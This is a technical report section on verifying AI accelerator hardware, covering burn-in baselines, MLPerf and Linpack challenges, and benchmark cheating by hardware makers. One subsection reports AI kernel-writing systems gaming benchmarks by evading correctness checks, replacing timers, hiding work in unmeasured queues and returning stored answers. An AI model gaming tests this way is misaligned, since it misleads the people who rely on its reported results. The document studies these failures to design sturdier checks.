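SuperBench also selects which tests to run. A statistical model uses each server's age and past faults to estimate how likely it is to fail during the next job. If the combined risk is too high, SuperBench adds tests one at a time, choosing whichever removes the most risk per minute. It calculates the reduction in risk from past results. For example, if the full set found ten defective servers and two of the tests would have found four of them, those two tests remove 40 per cent of the risk.

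Xiong and colleagues simulated a month of work on a cluster under three policies:

| Policy | Testing time per server | Mean time between incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 11.59 hours |
| All tests, before each job and after each incident | 100.40 hours | 236.26 hours |
| Tests that SuperBench selects | 7.96 hours | 262.05 hours |

Slightly more incidents occurred with the selected tests than with the full set, but the servers spent more time working. The simulation probably overstates the gains over no testing, because it assumes that the full set finds every fault.

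The results from real clusters matter more for verification. SuperBench rejected 10.36 per cent of some 3,000 new servers with more than 24,000 A100s. Many of the rejected servers were probably slow rather than dead, and most could presumably have signed a nonce. A test of the network adapters found faults in 6.04 per cent of all the servers, but the matrix multiplication (GEMM) test found them in only 0.23 per cent, so a challenge workload of only matrix multiplication would have missed nearly all the rejected servers.

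Those figures come from older chips, and operators now use newer procedures. Nebius includes SuperBench's benchmarks in its own tests. Crusoe runs up to 30 tests on each server and writes a new one whenever it discovers a new kind of failure in service. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) presents an AMD framework that checks GPUs, links and network cards before a server enters production. CoreWeave's *HPC Verification* describes how the company now also tests idle servers that are already in service.

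### Good chips of one model differ

A time limit has to allow for differences in speed between healthy chips. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) ran GEMM on over 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large clusters, each with a single GPU model, and ran its other programs on one of those clusters. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed GEMM on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres, with models ranging from the V100 to the H200.

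| Study | What varied | Workload | Spread in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | GPUs in one cluster | GEMM | 7–9% |
| | | Training a language model (BERT) | 8% |
| | | Training an image model (ResNet-50) | 22% |
| | | PageRank, limited by memory | 1% |
| Golden and colleagues | GPUs across clusters | GEMM | 1.64–14.04% |
| | Repeated runs on one GPU | GEMM | 0.98–6.46% |

Sinha and colleagues excluded outliers from these percentages. The slowest GPUs they tested took 1.5 times as long as the median for GEMM and 3.5 times as long for ResNet-50.

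Much of the difference comes from clock speed. Chips leave the factory slightly different, and each one lowers its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. In one air-cooled cluster, GPUs with a maximum clock of 1,530 MHz ran GEMM at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz, and runs took longer at lower clocks (correlation −0.97). Golden and colleagues found average clocks from about 945 to 1,980 MHz among 286,212 fully busy H100s. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that the problem is growing as transistors shrink.

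Suppose a verifier times GEMM on 10,000 accelerators and finds a spread of 9 per cent. It sets the limit 4.5 per cent above the median, the edge of the normal range as Sinha and colleagues define it. If the times followed a bell curve, about 35 genuine chips would fail. The real number would be higher, because their clusters had more slow outliers than a bell curve predicts. Retesting would clear few of these chips. Sinha and colleagues got consistent results on different days and at different times of day, and *PAL* (2024) reports that slow GPUs stay slow.

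The verifier could instead set the time limit so that the slowest genuine chip passes. If GEMM time is inversely proportional to clock speed, the slowest H100 in Meta's data takes 2.1 times as long as the fastest. An A100 would still fail that limit, since the full-power H100's rated speed is about 3.2 times the A100's. But the H100 PCIe would pass, because it has 76 per cent of the full-power version's rated speed. An H100 running at the top clock with half its arithmetic units not working would also pass.

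### Recording an enrolment baseline

Because these differences persist, a verifier can compare each chip with its own earlier results, rather than hold all chips to a limit loose enough for the slowest legitimate one to pass. This requires a baseline from when each chip was enrolled, and recording that baseline is probably the best use of burn-in for verification.

Burn-in is a good time to record a chip's baseline performance, because a chip new from its maker is less likely to be a substitute than one the operator has had for a year. Burn-in lasts long enough to measure both the chip's usual speed and how much that speed fluctuates, and measuring then adds no downtime. If every accelerator has to pass burn-in before it goes into service, each will have a baseline. The record would link the chip's public key to its times for several matrix sizes and number formats, its memory and link speeds,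 and the temperature, power, clock and software versions during the measurement. The verifier should take the measurements near the end of burn-in, after the weak chips have failed.

Golden and colleagues found that GEMM times differed by up to 14 per cent between GPUs but by no more than 6.5 per cent on a single GPU, so an individual limit might be about half as wide as a shared one. However, they measured the single-GPU variation over 1,000 runs of a short computation, and a baseline has to last for years.

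A speed baseline does not identify an individual chip. If speeds vary by 10 per cent and the verifier can reproduce each measurement to within 1 per cent, it can distinguish about ten groups, which in a cluster of 10,000 chips would average a thousand chips each. A faster substitute could also delay its reply to match the enrolled chip's usual time. The baseline therefore excludes only substitutes slower than the enrolled chip, though this is still stricter than excluding only those slower than the slowest chip of that model. Identifying an individual chip requires finer physical measurements, such as those in tests designed for untrusted operators.

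### What makes a baseline go out of date

Genuine hardware can become less reliable and slower with age. Xiong and colleagues found that the average time between a server's incidents fell from 719.4 hours at the first incident to 151.7 hours at the twentieth. An A100's HBM also has spare rows that replace failing ones. Among servers where this replacement had handled more than ten memory errors, 83.3 per cent ran some workloads more slowly, compared with 5.6 per cent of those with one to ten errors. A verifier therefore could not tell a worn chip from a decoy by speed alone.

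Replacement chips have no baseline. At the Illinois supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 45 new baselines annually. An operator could divert a working accelerator by reporting it as broken and enrolling the replacement, so the verifier would have to account for the old chip as well as measure the new one.

A server's cooling can change suddenly. *Working with GPUs* (vineethac, 2026) describes several eight-GPU servers that began to fail DCGM's level 3 tests after a routine upgrade to their management firmware. The GPUs were overheating and slowing down, but the engineer found no hardware fault in them. In the clusters that Sinha and colleagues studied, water cooling reduced the differences in temperature but not in speed.

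Software matters about as much as differences between chips. Nvidia found that partners' clusters routinely fell 8 to 12 per cent short of its reference speed on identical hardware because of settings in the operating system, firmware and communication library. Nvidia and AMD release new versions of their GPU software every month or two, and Xiong and colleagues advise operators to retune their tests after every driver or firmware update.

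The verifier could measure a new baseline after each change, but an operator might then lower it step by step until a weaker chip passed. It would be safer for the verifier to keep a few genuine accelerators of the same model, run each new driver on them and adjust every baseline by the difference. This would not correct for cooling, which varies between buildings and even within a rack. Counting clock cycles instead of seconds would remove most of the effect of cooling, because running time depends closely on clock speed, but the verifier would then need a clock reading that the operator could not falsify.

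### Who should run the burn-in

Operators usually run burn-in themselves, on software they can alter. A false result at enrolment does more lasting damage than one in a later check. For example, an operator could lower a chip's power limit during burn-in to record a slow baseline, which a weaker chip could then match for years.

In some commercial arrangements, an outsider already sets the test. *Cluster Requirements*, from the GPU-time marketplace SF Compute, makes acceptance of a supplier's cluster depend on SF Compute's own validation suite. For enrolment, a verifier could also send an inspector to boot the new servers from the verifier's own drive and stay while the tests run. All the servers can run the tests at once, so at CoreWeave's pace an inspector could cover a whole delivery in about a day.

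The other option is to enrol the chip before the operator receives it. Nebius's factory tests happen early enough, but Nebius is the operator and controls them. A server maker may not be neutral either, as the charges against people linked to Super Micro suggest, although two of the three defendants have not been convicted. The chip maker is better placed because it already tests its chips and can record which key belongs to which die. Its measurements would not reflect the finished server's cooling, power supply and links, so an inspector would have to measure the chip again after installation. Comparing the results with the factory record would help show whether the operator had slowed the chip down for the inspection.

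## MLPerf and Linpack

Acceptance testing often ends with a job that spans many servers, such as the Linpack runs at Nebius. A verifier who wants to confirm a whole declared cluster needs such a test, and two public benchmarks already work at that scale. MLPerf measures how long a system takes to train and run real AI models. Linpack, the test behind the Top500 list of supercomputers, measures how long it takes to solve a very large system of linear equations.

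### What MLPerf measures

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a required quality. It sets a quality target because some shortcuts, such as less precise arithmetic, speed up each step but produce a worse model. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues point out in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) that the damage may appear only late in training.

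In the June 2026 round, CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, to the benchmark's target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Reaching that target takes only a little training. The run used 276 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek used about 2.8 million, on slower chips, to train the original model.

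MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. A program called LoadGen sends queries to the system and records the responses. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes four patterns of traffic, ranging from one query at a time to "offline", where all the queries arrive at once. In the April 2026 results, Nvidia lists about 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per second for the language model DeepSeek-R1 in the offline pattern.

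### One chip among thousands

The GPUs in a training job constantly exchange results, so a good training time is evidence that the drivers, the communication software and the network between the servers work. DCGM's tests cannot check that network because they run on a single server.

A cluster's MLPerf training time is poor evidence about any single chip. CoreWeave also ran DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs, in 5.54 minutes, and on 4,096, in 3.09 minutes. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 GPUs made the run only 2.7 times as fast, though the company calls the scaling near-linear. If the trend between 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs holds for small changes, removing one GPU from the largest cluster would add about a hundredth of a second to the run. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* puts the uncertainty in most results at very roughly 5 per cent, even after averaging several runs. On the same trend, the largest cluster could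 be missing about 600 GPUs and still finish within that margin.

A faulty chip is harder to overlook than a missing one because the GPUs wait for each other at every step, so one slow chip can delay the rest. This helps an honest operator find faults, but a dishonest operator knows which chips are missing and can set up the job to use only those it has. The number of accelerators in an MLPerf result comes from the submitter's own description.

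At best, a cluster benchmark establishes a minimum for an operator's total computing power, not a maximum, because an operator with more chips than it declared can run the test on only some of them.

### MLPerf's rules and a hostile operator

MLPerf has a closed division for comparing hardware and an open division for new methods. In the closed division, submitters may rewrite the software, but the model must stay mathematically equivalent to MLPerf's reference version, and they may change only certain training settings. Submitters publish their code and logs, and competitors review them. These measures don't prevent a hostile operator from publishing one program and running another.

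A verifier could measure the finished model's quality by running it on test data, but a good score would prove only that somebody trained the model at some time. The operator could have trained it months earlier and waited a plausible few minutes before handing it over. MLPerf has checks for training that goes suspiciously well. Dell Technologies describes a program that checks how a submitted model converges (approaches its target), and MLCommons adjusts results that needed fewer passes through the data than the reference version. Both checks depend on the submitter's logs.

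The verifier could choose the model's random starting values, so that the finished model depended on them. But to check that the training started from those values, the verifier would have to repeat some of it, and the results might not match exactly. Mattson and colleagues saw considerable differences between runs of a benchmark in which a program learns the board game Go, even when the runs used the same random seed.

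The MLPerf Inference rules ban caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it when the same question returns. Real services do cache, but the benchmark's data sets are small enough for a large system to store whole. The rules also ban optimisations that recognise the benchmark, its data or its seed. Bans like these are effective against an operator who intends to break them only to the extent that breaches can be detected. Companies have broken similar bans on other benchmarks.

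The seeds offer little protection against stored answers. LoadGen uses them to choose the questions and, in some patterns, their timing. Under MLPerf's submission rules, a working-group chair sends the seeds to submitters a week before results are due, which gives them time to work out the answers. Even a seed released one second before the test would not help much, because it only selects from questions that are already public. The standard image-classification data has 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, and a list of all the answers would take up about 100 kilobytes. The verifier therefore needs new questions. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* mentions a check that replaces the standard data with a custom set. This would prevent the use of stored answers if the verifier kept the new data secret until the timed test began.

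Other compliance tests are designed to catch particular kinds of cheating. LoadGen does not normally check answers during the timed run, so one test records a random sample of those answers and compares them with the answers from a separate accuracy run. Another test measures whether the system answers repeated questions faster than unique ones, which would suggest caching. A system that had stored every answer beforehand would pass this second test because it would answer repeated and unique questions equally fast.

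A hostile operator would also know when a compliance test was running. MLPerf has submitters run these tests themselves, and LoadGen switches to test mode when it finds a file called audit.config in its working directory. Any other program on the machine can look for the same file and follow the rules only while it is there. MLPerf presents the tests as a basic check on some of its rules that complements outside audits. It requires only one test for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, and none for the older GPT-J.

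Under the *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor logs in remotely or watches a shared screen while the submitter types the commands. The auditor compares the hardware with its description, reruns chosen benchmarks and accepts differences of up to about 2 per cent. All of these checks rely on what the machine reports, which the operator can alter, as with DCGM.

Jiang also suggests asking the submitter to alter the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. An honest system should then give bad answers at about the same speed, while a system that returns stored answers would keep giving good ones. A verifier could strengthen this check by choosing a random alteration after the test begins and computing a few of the altered model's answers itself. The operator could not prepare for every possible alteration. This check and the custom data are MLPerf's most useful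 defences against a hostile operator, although neither shows which chip did the work.

*MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes a stricter process for phones. The organisers build the test app themselves, install it on a device they have reset to its factory state, and accept a submitted result only if their own is within 5 per cent of it. Doing the same for a data centre would require an inspector on site.

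Review by competitors catches errors. In the first MLPerf Inference round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, including missed quality targets and misread rules. MLPerf published 166 of those results. Rival states might examine each other's results just as closely. But MLPerf's reviewers can usually buy or rent the hardware and repeat the test, and a state could not do that with another state's cluster.

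### What tuning does to a time limit

An honest operator with mediocre software must be able to meet the time limit, but a dishonest one with a cheaper chip and excellent software must not. MLPerf's results suggest that the range of suitable limits can be narrow. Nvidia raised the speed of a GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s in three months, a factor of 1.27, by changing only software. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the previous model, the GB200, for the same number of chips. If the GB200 gained as much from the new software, it would be at most 1.26 times slower than a GB300 on the old software.

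Tuning can sometimes eliminate the performance gap between chips of the same generation. CoreWeave trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller language model, on 64 B200s in just under 27 minutes and says that its tuning made them perform like higher-end chips.

Power draw also affects run time. The benchmarking company KRAI ran the same job on two Nvidia Hopper chips, the GH200 and the H200. The GH200s took 30 to 35 per cent longer, which KRAI attributes largely to their lower power draw (about 510 W, compared with 700 W for the H200s). A time limit loose enough to pass those GH200s would also pass a cluster of H200s with about a quarter of its chips missing.

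Training settings can affect training time far more than software or power. In the open division, the server maker HPE cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B on one rack of GB300s from 475 minutes to 50. It shortened the warm-up, the early phase in which updates to the model are smaller, and processed less data per update. A verifier would have to specify these settings and find a way to confirm that the operator used them.

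One response is to forbid changes to the code. *Benchmark Overview*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory, does so for baseline runs, although it allows other compiler options and, usually, other libraries. A ban would make honest operators' results more alike, but a hostile operator could still secretly run faster code, because a remote verifier sees only the answer and the time. It would be better to give honest operators the fastest code available and set the time limit from the best time that a suspected substitute could achieve. MLPerf is a good source for both the code and the times, because submitters publish them together. Ten of AMD's partners came within 6 per cent of AMD's own results on two language models.

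The verifier would also need its own clock, because the MLPerf Training rules that Mattson and colleagues describe exclude system start-up and up to 20 minutes of model preparation from the measured time. Those 20 minutes are ten times as long as CoreWeave's timed run, and an operator could do a great deal of work in them. Inference is easier to time from outside because the verifier could run LoadGen on its own machine, using MLPerf's "network" division, in which LoadGen sends queries over a network.

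### Linpack and its residual check

High Performance Linpack (HPL) solves the equation Ax = b. A is a square table of numbers with n rows, b is a list of n numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. HPL works in 64-bit arithmetic and uses Gaussian elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations, most of them in matrix multiplications.

HPL then puts x back into the equations and measures how far they are from balancing. Dongarra and Langou (2008), in *The Problem with the Linpack Benchmark 1.0 Matrix Generator*, give the formula that HPL has used since version 2.0:

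r = ‖Ax − b‖∞ / [nε(‖A‖∞‖x‖∞ + ‖b‖∞)]

HPL accepts the answer if r is below 16. The difference Ax − b is the residual, which would be zero for a perfect solution. The notation ‖ ‖∞ means the largest entry in a list of numbers or the largest row total in a matrix, ignoring the signs of the entries. The constant ε, about 10⁻¹⁶, is the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing by these quantities allows for the rounding that any machine would produce when doing the computation correctly, so the verifier does not need an identical chip to check the answer.

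Checking a solution takes only about 2n² operations, because it requires just one multiplication of the matrix by a list. Solving takes n/3 times as many. The fastest machine on the Top500 list of June 2008 used n = 2,236,927, so its solution took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 750,000 times as many as the check. The matrix would fill 40 terabytes, but the solution x takes only 18 MB, and the verifier can regenerate the matrix row by row without storing it.

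The same method could test a single accelerator. With n = 90,000, the matrix fills 65 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. The full-power H100 is rated at 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so it would need at least 7 seconds to solve the system. It would return a 720-kilobyte solution, which a laptop could check quickly.

### Known and structured matrices

HPL's matrix is predictable. Dongarra and Langou point out that in version 1.0 it depends only on n. An operator could therefore work out the answer in advance, as with gpu-burn's fixed seed.

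Some values of n also produce a defective matrix. In May 2007 a large computer manufacturer ran HPL for twenty hours with n = 2,220,032, and the result failed the check although nothing was wrong with the hardware or software. HPL filled the matrix column by column from a sequence of pseudo-random numbers that repeated after 2³¹ terms. With n = 65,536, which is 2¹⁶, the sequence repeats after 32,768 columns, so the second half of the matrix duplicates the first. A system of equations whose matrix has identical columns has no unique solution, but a run of this size still passed the check in HPL 1.0. Rounding errors masked the defect, and a small residual shows only that x nearly satisfies the equations.

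A dishonest operator could exploit the repetition to give an exact solution without computing it. HPL takes b from the same sequence, as if it were one more column of A. When n = 65,536, b is identical to the first column of A, so a 1 followed by 65,535 zeros solves the system exactly.

HPL 2.0 has a much longer sequence and a better check, but neither change makes the matrix A unpredictable. A verifier would need to generate A from a nonce. Changing only b is not enough, because an operator who has already done the elimination for A can solve for each new b in about 2n² operations.

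HPL-MxP, a newer variant for AI hardware, has a different weakness. It lets the machine do the elimination in low precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. To keep the low-precision step stable, it uses a matrix whose diagonal entries are much larger than the others. But such a matrix also lets the operator use a shortcut, Jacobi's method, which involves guessing x, solving each equation for its diagonal unknown using the current guesses for the rest, and repeating.

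Suppose that the off-diagonal entries are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and that each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. With n = 90,000, each round of iteration would shrink the error about 250-fold, so seven rounds would give about 16 correct digits. Those seven rounds would take about 113 billion operations, compared with 486 trillion for elimination. A competition can forbid this shortcut, but a verifier who receives only x could not tell whether it had been used.

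With an unstructured random matrix, the operator can't use this shortcut but could still do the elimination in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic and refine the answer afterwards. On paper, a GeForce RTX 5090 would finish the elimination in under 5 seconds, faster than an H100 that followed HPL's rules, and the 32-bit matrix would just about fit in the card's memory. Whoever sets the time limit would have to assume that the operator uses this trick.

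The verifier could let honest operators use low precision too, and some would need it. Nvidia rates the B300, a recent AI chip, at only about 1.3 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so it would take over six minutes to solve the system by HPL's rules. But in 16-bit formats, the rounding errors on a large unstructured matrix would probably be too big for simple refinement to correct. Multiplying random matrices instead avoids this problem and tests the tensor cores in the formats that AI uses.

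### Both tests against the six requirements

| Requirement | MLPerf | Linpack (HPL) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable input | No, unless the verifier supplies new data or alters the model | No, but a nonce could generate the matrix |
| Checkable answer | Inference: by recomputing a sample. Training: only by repeating some of the work | Yes, at 3/n of the cost of solving |
| Tie to the device key | None | None |
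| Time limit that excludes substitutes | Weak, because tuning can matter as much as the chip | Weak for cheaper cards that use lower precision |
| Coverage of the chip | Arithmetic, memory, links and software, but only in total | Similar, but without AI's low-precision formats |
| Tolerable cost | Minutes to hours, on every chip in the run | Seconds for one chip, many hours for a large cluster |

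MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require each traffic pattern in an Inference submission to run for at least ten minutes, and each compliance run adds at least ten more. A training run on thousands of chips may be shorter, but none of those chips can do other work during it.

Tying the answer to device keys is harder for a cluster than for a single chip, because one result would need signatures from thousands of keys. HPL might make this easier because each process generates its own part of the matrix A and works on it locally. Elimination leaves two triangular matrices whose product is A with its rows reordered. In a modified version, each chip could sign a digest of its share of these matrices, and the verifier could then request a few random rows of one and columns of the other. Multiplying a row by a column should reproduce one entry of A in only about 2n operations. A wrong entry would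 point to the chips that supplied the numbers, so a single run could give evidence about individual chips as well as the cluster. As with DCGM, though, each chip would have to sign only work it had done itself.

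## Special-casing and precomputed answers

An operator that knows a test in advance can prepare for it. It can work out the answers beforehand if the test has a fixed seed, as gpu-burn does, or public questions, as MLPerf does. It can also special-case the test, which means recognising it and treating it differently from ordinary work. Hardware companies have special-cased benchmarks for more than twenty years, usually to sell products. Since 2025, AI programs that write GPU code have found many of the same tricks and some new ones.

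The documented cases involve four kinds of failure, often in combination:

1. Stored answers: the machine returns a result that it already had.
2. Recognition of the test: the machine detects the test and changes its behaviour while the test runs.
3. Cheaper computation: the machine does less work than the test intends but gets an answer that the test accepts.
4. Interference with the clock: the measured time leaves out some of the work.

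### Drivers, phones and a compiler

3DMark03 was a benchmark that scored a graphics card on how fast it drew scenes like those in video games. *Audit Report* (2003), by the benchmark's developer, Futuremark, describes how Nvidia's driver (the software that passes a program's commands to the card) recognised the benchmark. The driver detected the loading screen and particular shaders, the small programs that compute how surfaces look. It then reduced the card's work by skipping commands to clear the previous image, cutting off the sky just outside the camera's view, and replacing the water shader with one that needed less computation and drew a similar picture.

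These tricks worked because the camera followed a fixed path. Members of Futuremark's testing programme, who had a version with a movable camera, noticed that parts of the scenes looked wrong. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the test that kept the amount of work the same, such as swapping two registers (storage slots in the processor) in a shader. The driver no longer recognised the test, and the score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, which means that recognition had inflated it by 24 per cent. The score of an ATI card fell by 1.9 per cent.

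Futuremark released the altered test as a patch. In June, The Register (2003) reported a joint statement in which Futuremark and Nvidia withdrew the charge of cheating. In September, Futuremark (2003) published guidelines on acceptable driver optimisations. Meanwhile, a later Nvidia driver restored the optimisations that the patch had disabled, and Tom's Hardware measured a rise in score from 4,729 to 5,715 on the same model of card.

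Phone makers used benchmark recognition to raise processor power rather than to cut work. In 2013, 3DMark removed several Samsung and HTC devices from its rankings. According to PhoneArena's *Huawei P20 Pro and other models get delisted from benchmark app*, the companies had allegedly made the processors run at top speed whenever a benchmark app was open. *Huawei Ascend P7 delisted from 3DMark rankings*, by UL, the testing company that now owns 3DMark, reports that the phone scored 7,462 in the public 3DMark app and 5,816 in a renamed copy.

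After the website AnandTech reported suspicious scores from newer Huawei phones, UL (2018) tested three models with the public app and with a private version that no manufacturer had seen. Both versions ran the same tests, but the public app gave scores up to 47 per cent higher. UL concluded that the phones recognised the app by name and switched on a hidden "Performance Mode" that overrode their usual power settings. It removed four models from its rankings. Huawei promised to let users switch the mode on themselves, and Android Authority (2018) reported that UL would then reinstate the scores.

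The most recent large case involves Intel's compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor. In 2024 the industry consortium SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results from its CPU 2017 test suite, by Tom's Hardware's count. Server makers use the suite to compare processors. The compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the suite's program for converting XML documents into other formats. SPEC objected that the technique had little use elsewhere, but did not allege that the output was wrong.

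SPEC's warning did not explain how SPEC had detected the optimisation, but the effect is visible in its published results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two Intel processors with similar cores. The newer one, tested with a compiler version that lacked the optimisation, was faster on nine of ten programs but much slower on the tenth, the XML converter. ServeTheHome puts the gain in overall score at a single-digit percentage. Intel had already removed the optimisation from its compiler when SPEC stopped publishing results that used it. SPEC left the old results in its database with the warning.

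### GPU code written by AI

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. KernelBench, from Stanford, is a set of 250 tasks in which an AI model must write kernels that do the same computation as existing code, but faster. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an AI system whose kernels it said were 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outsiders could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a flaw in the test program that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

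In later work at the same company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws like these.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, rejected 589 AI-written kernels for such tricks, or 14.5 per cent of all submissions. Of the rejected kernels, 259 computed in a lower precision than the task required and converted the result afterwards. Another 134 replaced the timer's functions with their own, and 100 put work in a queue that the timer did not measure. A further 67 stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. In an early version of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained to write fast kernels, 82 of 250 programs used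 an unmeasured queue, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times.

A program can score well by returning stored answers if the test reuses its inputs. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-written program that identified its input by the memory address and a few sampled values, then returned the stored result. It scored a speedup of 5,309 times, compared with 20 times on new inputs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) also reports this reuse of inputs, and *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) closed the loophole by refilling the inputs before every timed run.

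The problem affects NPUs, another type of AI accelerator, as well as GPUs. *CANN Bench* (2026) needed defences against stored outputs and altered timers on NPUs. The AI systems found these tricks without being taught them, while searching for a higher score. An operator could use such a system on a verifier's challenge, so a verifier should assume that someone will find any weakness that is easy to exploit.

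### Which failures a remote challenge prevents

Suppose a verifier sends a fresh nonce, the chip generates its inputs from it, and the verifier times the reply on its own clock.

| Failure | Documented example | Against this remote challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Kernels that returned saved outputs | Does not work if the nonce is long enough and affects all the costly work |
| Recognition of the test | Huawei's hidden performance mode | Still works, because a challenge is easy to recognise |
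| Cheaper computation | 16-bit arithmetic in a 32-bit task | Still works unless the workload and tolerance exclude it |
| Interference with the clock | Kernels that replaced the timer | Mostly does not work, because the operator cannot reach the clock |

A tested program can usually manipulate the timer only if the timer runs somewhere the program can access. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel cannot access, and a clock in another building is even harder to reach. Hiding work in a second queue doesn't help either, because the chip can't send a correct reply before the result exists.

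The verifier still has to choose carefully when to start and stop the timer. Some AI-written kernels returned an empty object that did its computing only when the test program read it, after the timing had ended. To prevent this, the verifier should stop the timer only when it has received a digest that commits the operator to the complete result. It should start the timer when it sends the nonce, and accept that anything the operator does earlier is not timed. For example, the operator might load its fastest code and let the chip cool so that it can run at a higher clock speed.

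A reply can also be too fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives an example for the full-power H100. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations, so at the chip's rated 990 trillion FLOP/s it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any shorter time means that something is wrong. A verifier could apply the same rule to catch stored answers or several chips working together, but it would catch only careless operators, because others would wait before replying.

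### The arithmetic of stored answers

A test with no random input has one answer, so the operator only has to compute it once. DCGM's memory test, which uses five published byte values, is an example. A test with a random seed of s bits has up to 2ˢ answers. The table assumes that the operator takes one GPU-second to compute each answer and stores it as a 32-byte digest.

| Seed | Answers | Time on one GPU | Time on 10,000 GPUs | Storage |
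|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 second | – | 32 bytes |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 136 years | 5 days | 137 GB |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 billion years | 58 million years | 590 million TB |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10³¹ years | 1.1 × 10²⁷ years | 1.1 × 10²⁸ TB |

A 32-bit seed is therefore too short. Computing the full set of answers takes 1.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The set fits on an ordinary disk, and because the answers depend on the seed and not on the chip, the operator pays once and can put a copy beside every decoy. Also asking for random rows of the result would help only a little. If the operator stored a digest for each of 8,192 rows, the set would grow to about 1,100 TB, which a data centre can hold.

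Storing only some of the answers is much less useful to the operator. Computing a tenth of them would take half a day on 10,000 GPUs, and a decoy with that tenth would pass one challenge in ten. The decoy would need 99.3 per cent of the answers to have an even chance of passing a hundred challenges in a row.

A 128-bit nonce makes all this infeasible, provided that the program uses all 128 bits. The standard C function that sets gpu-burn's seed accepts only 32 bits, so it would drop the rest of a longer nonce. The nonce also has to affect the part of the work that takes the most computation, so in Linpack it has to change the matrix, not just the right-hand side.

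Some computations give the same answer whatever the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found a KernelBench task that applies softmax to its input and takes the mean. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1 divided by the length of the list, and a program could pass by returning that constant.

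Matrix multiplication can have a milder form of this problem. gpu-burn's random numbers lie between 0 and 10, so each entry of the product is a sum of 8,192 positive terms that average 25. Nearly every entry falls within 3 per cent of 204,800. An operator who sums the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other can estimate nearly every entry to within about 1.1 per cent, with roughly a five-thousandth of the work. A verifier that allowed an error of 1.5 per cent would accept almost all of these estimates. Drawing the random numbers from a range centred on zero removes this shortcut.

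### What randomness does not fix

Even with unpredictable inputs, an operator may know a faster method than the verifier had in mind. In one KernelBench task, the standard code multiplies a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere off the diagonal) by an ordinary one as if both were full. The system that Lange and colleagues built wrote a kernel that only scales each row of the ordinary matrix. This kernel gave the correct answer and ran 51 times as fast as the standard code. That is a good optimisation in ordinary software, but in a verification test the chip would do almost none of the arithmetic the verifier wanted to measure.

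Full random matrices leave less room for shortcuts, but some remain. Strassen's method, published in 1969, splits each matrix into quarters and combines them with seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. Splitting the quarters again reduces the multiplication work further. For the thousand 16-bit multiplications proposed as an addition to DCGM, two levels of splitting would in theory cut the A100's minimum time from 3.5 seconds to 2.7, and three levels would cut it to just under 2.4, close to the H100 PCIe's 2.2. The method's extra additions and larger rounding errors would offset some of the gain, but a verifier who sets the limit at 3 seconds still can't assume that no A100 can meet it.

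Patterns in the inputs also help the operator. In one task set by Budanaz and colleagues, AI agents had to write a program that found a match in a long list, and they could read the code that generated the practice lists. That code always put the match in the same region. Twelve of the final programs searched there first and gave wrong answers when a match came earlier. The researchers caught them because the test used a different generator, which the agents could not read.

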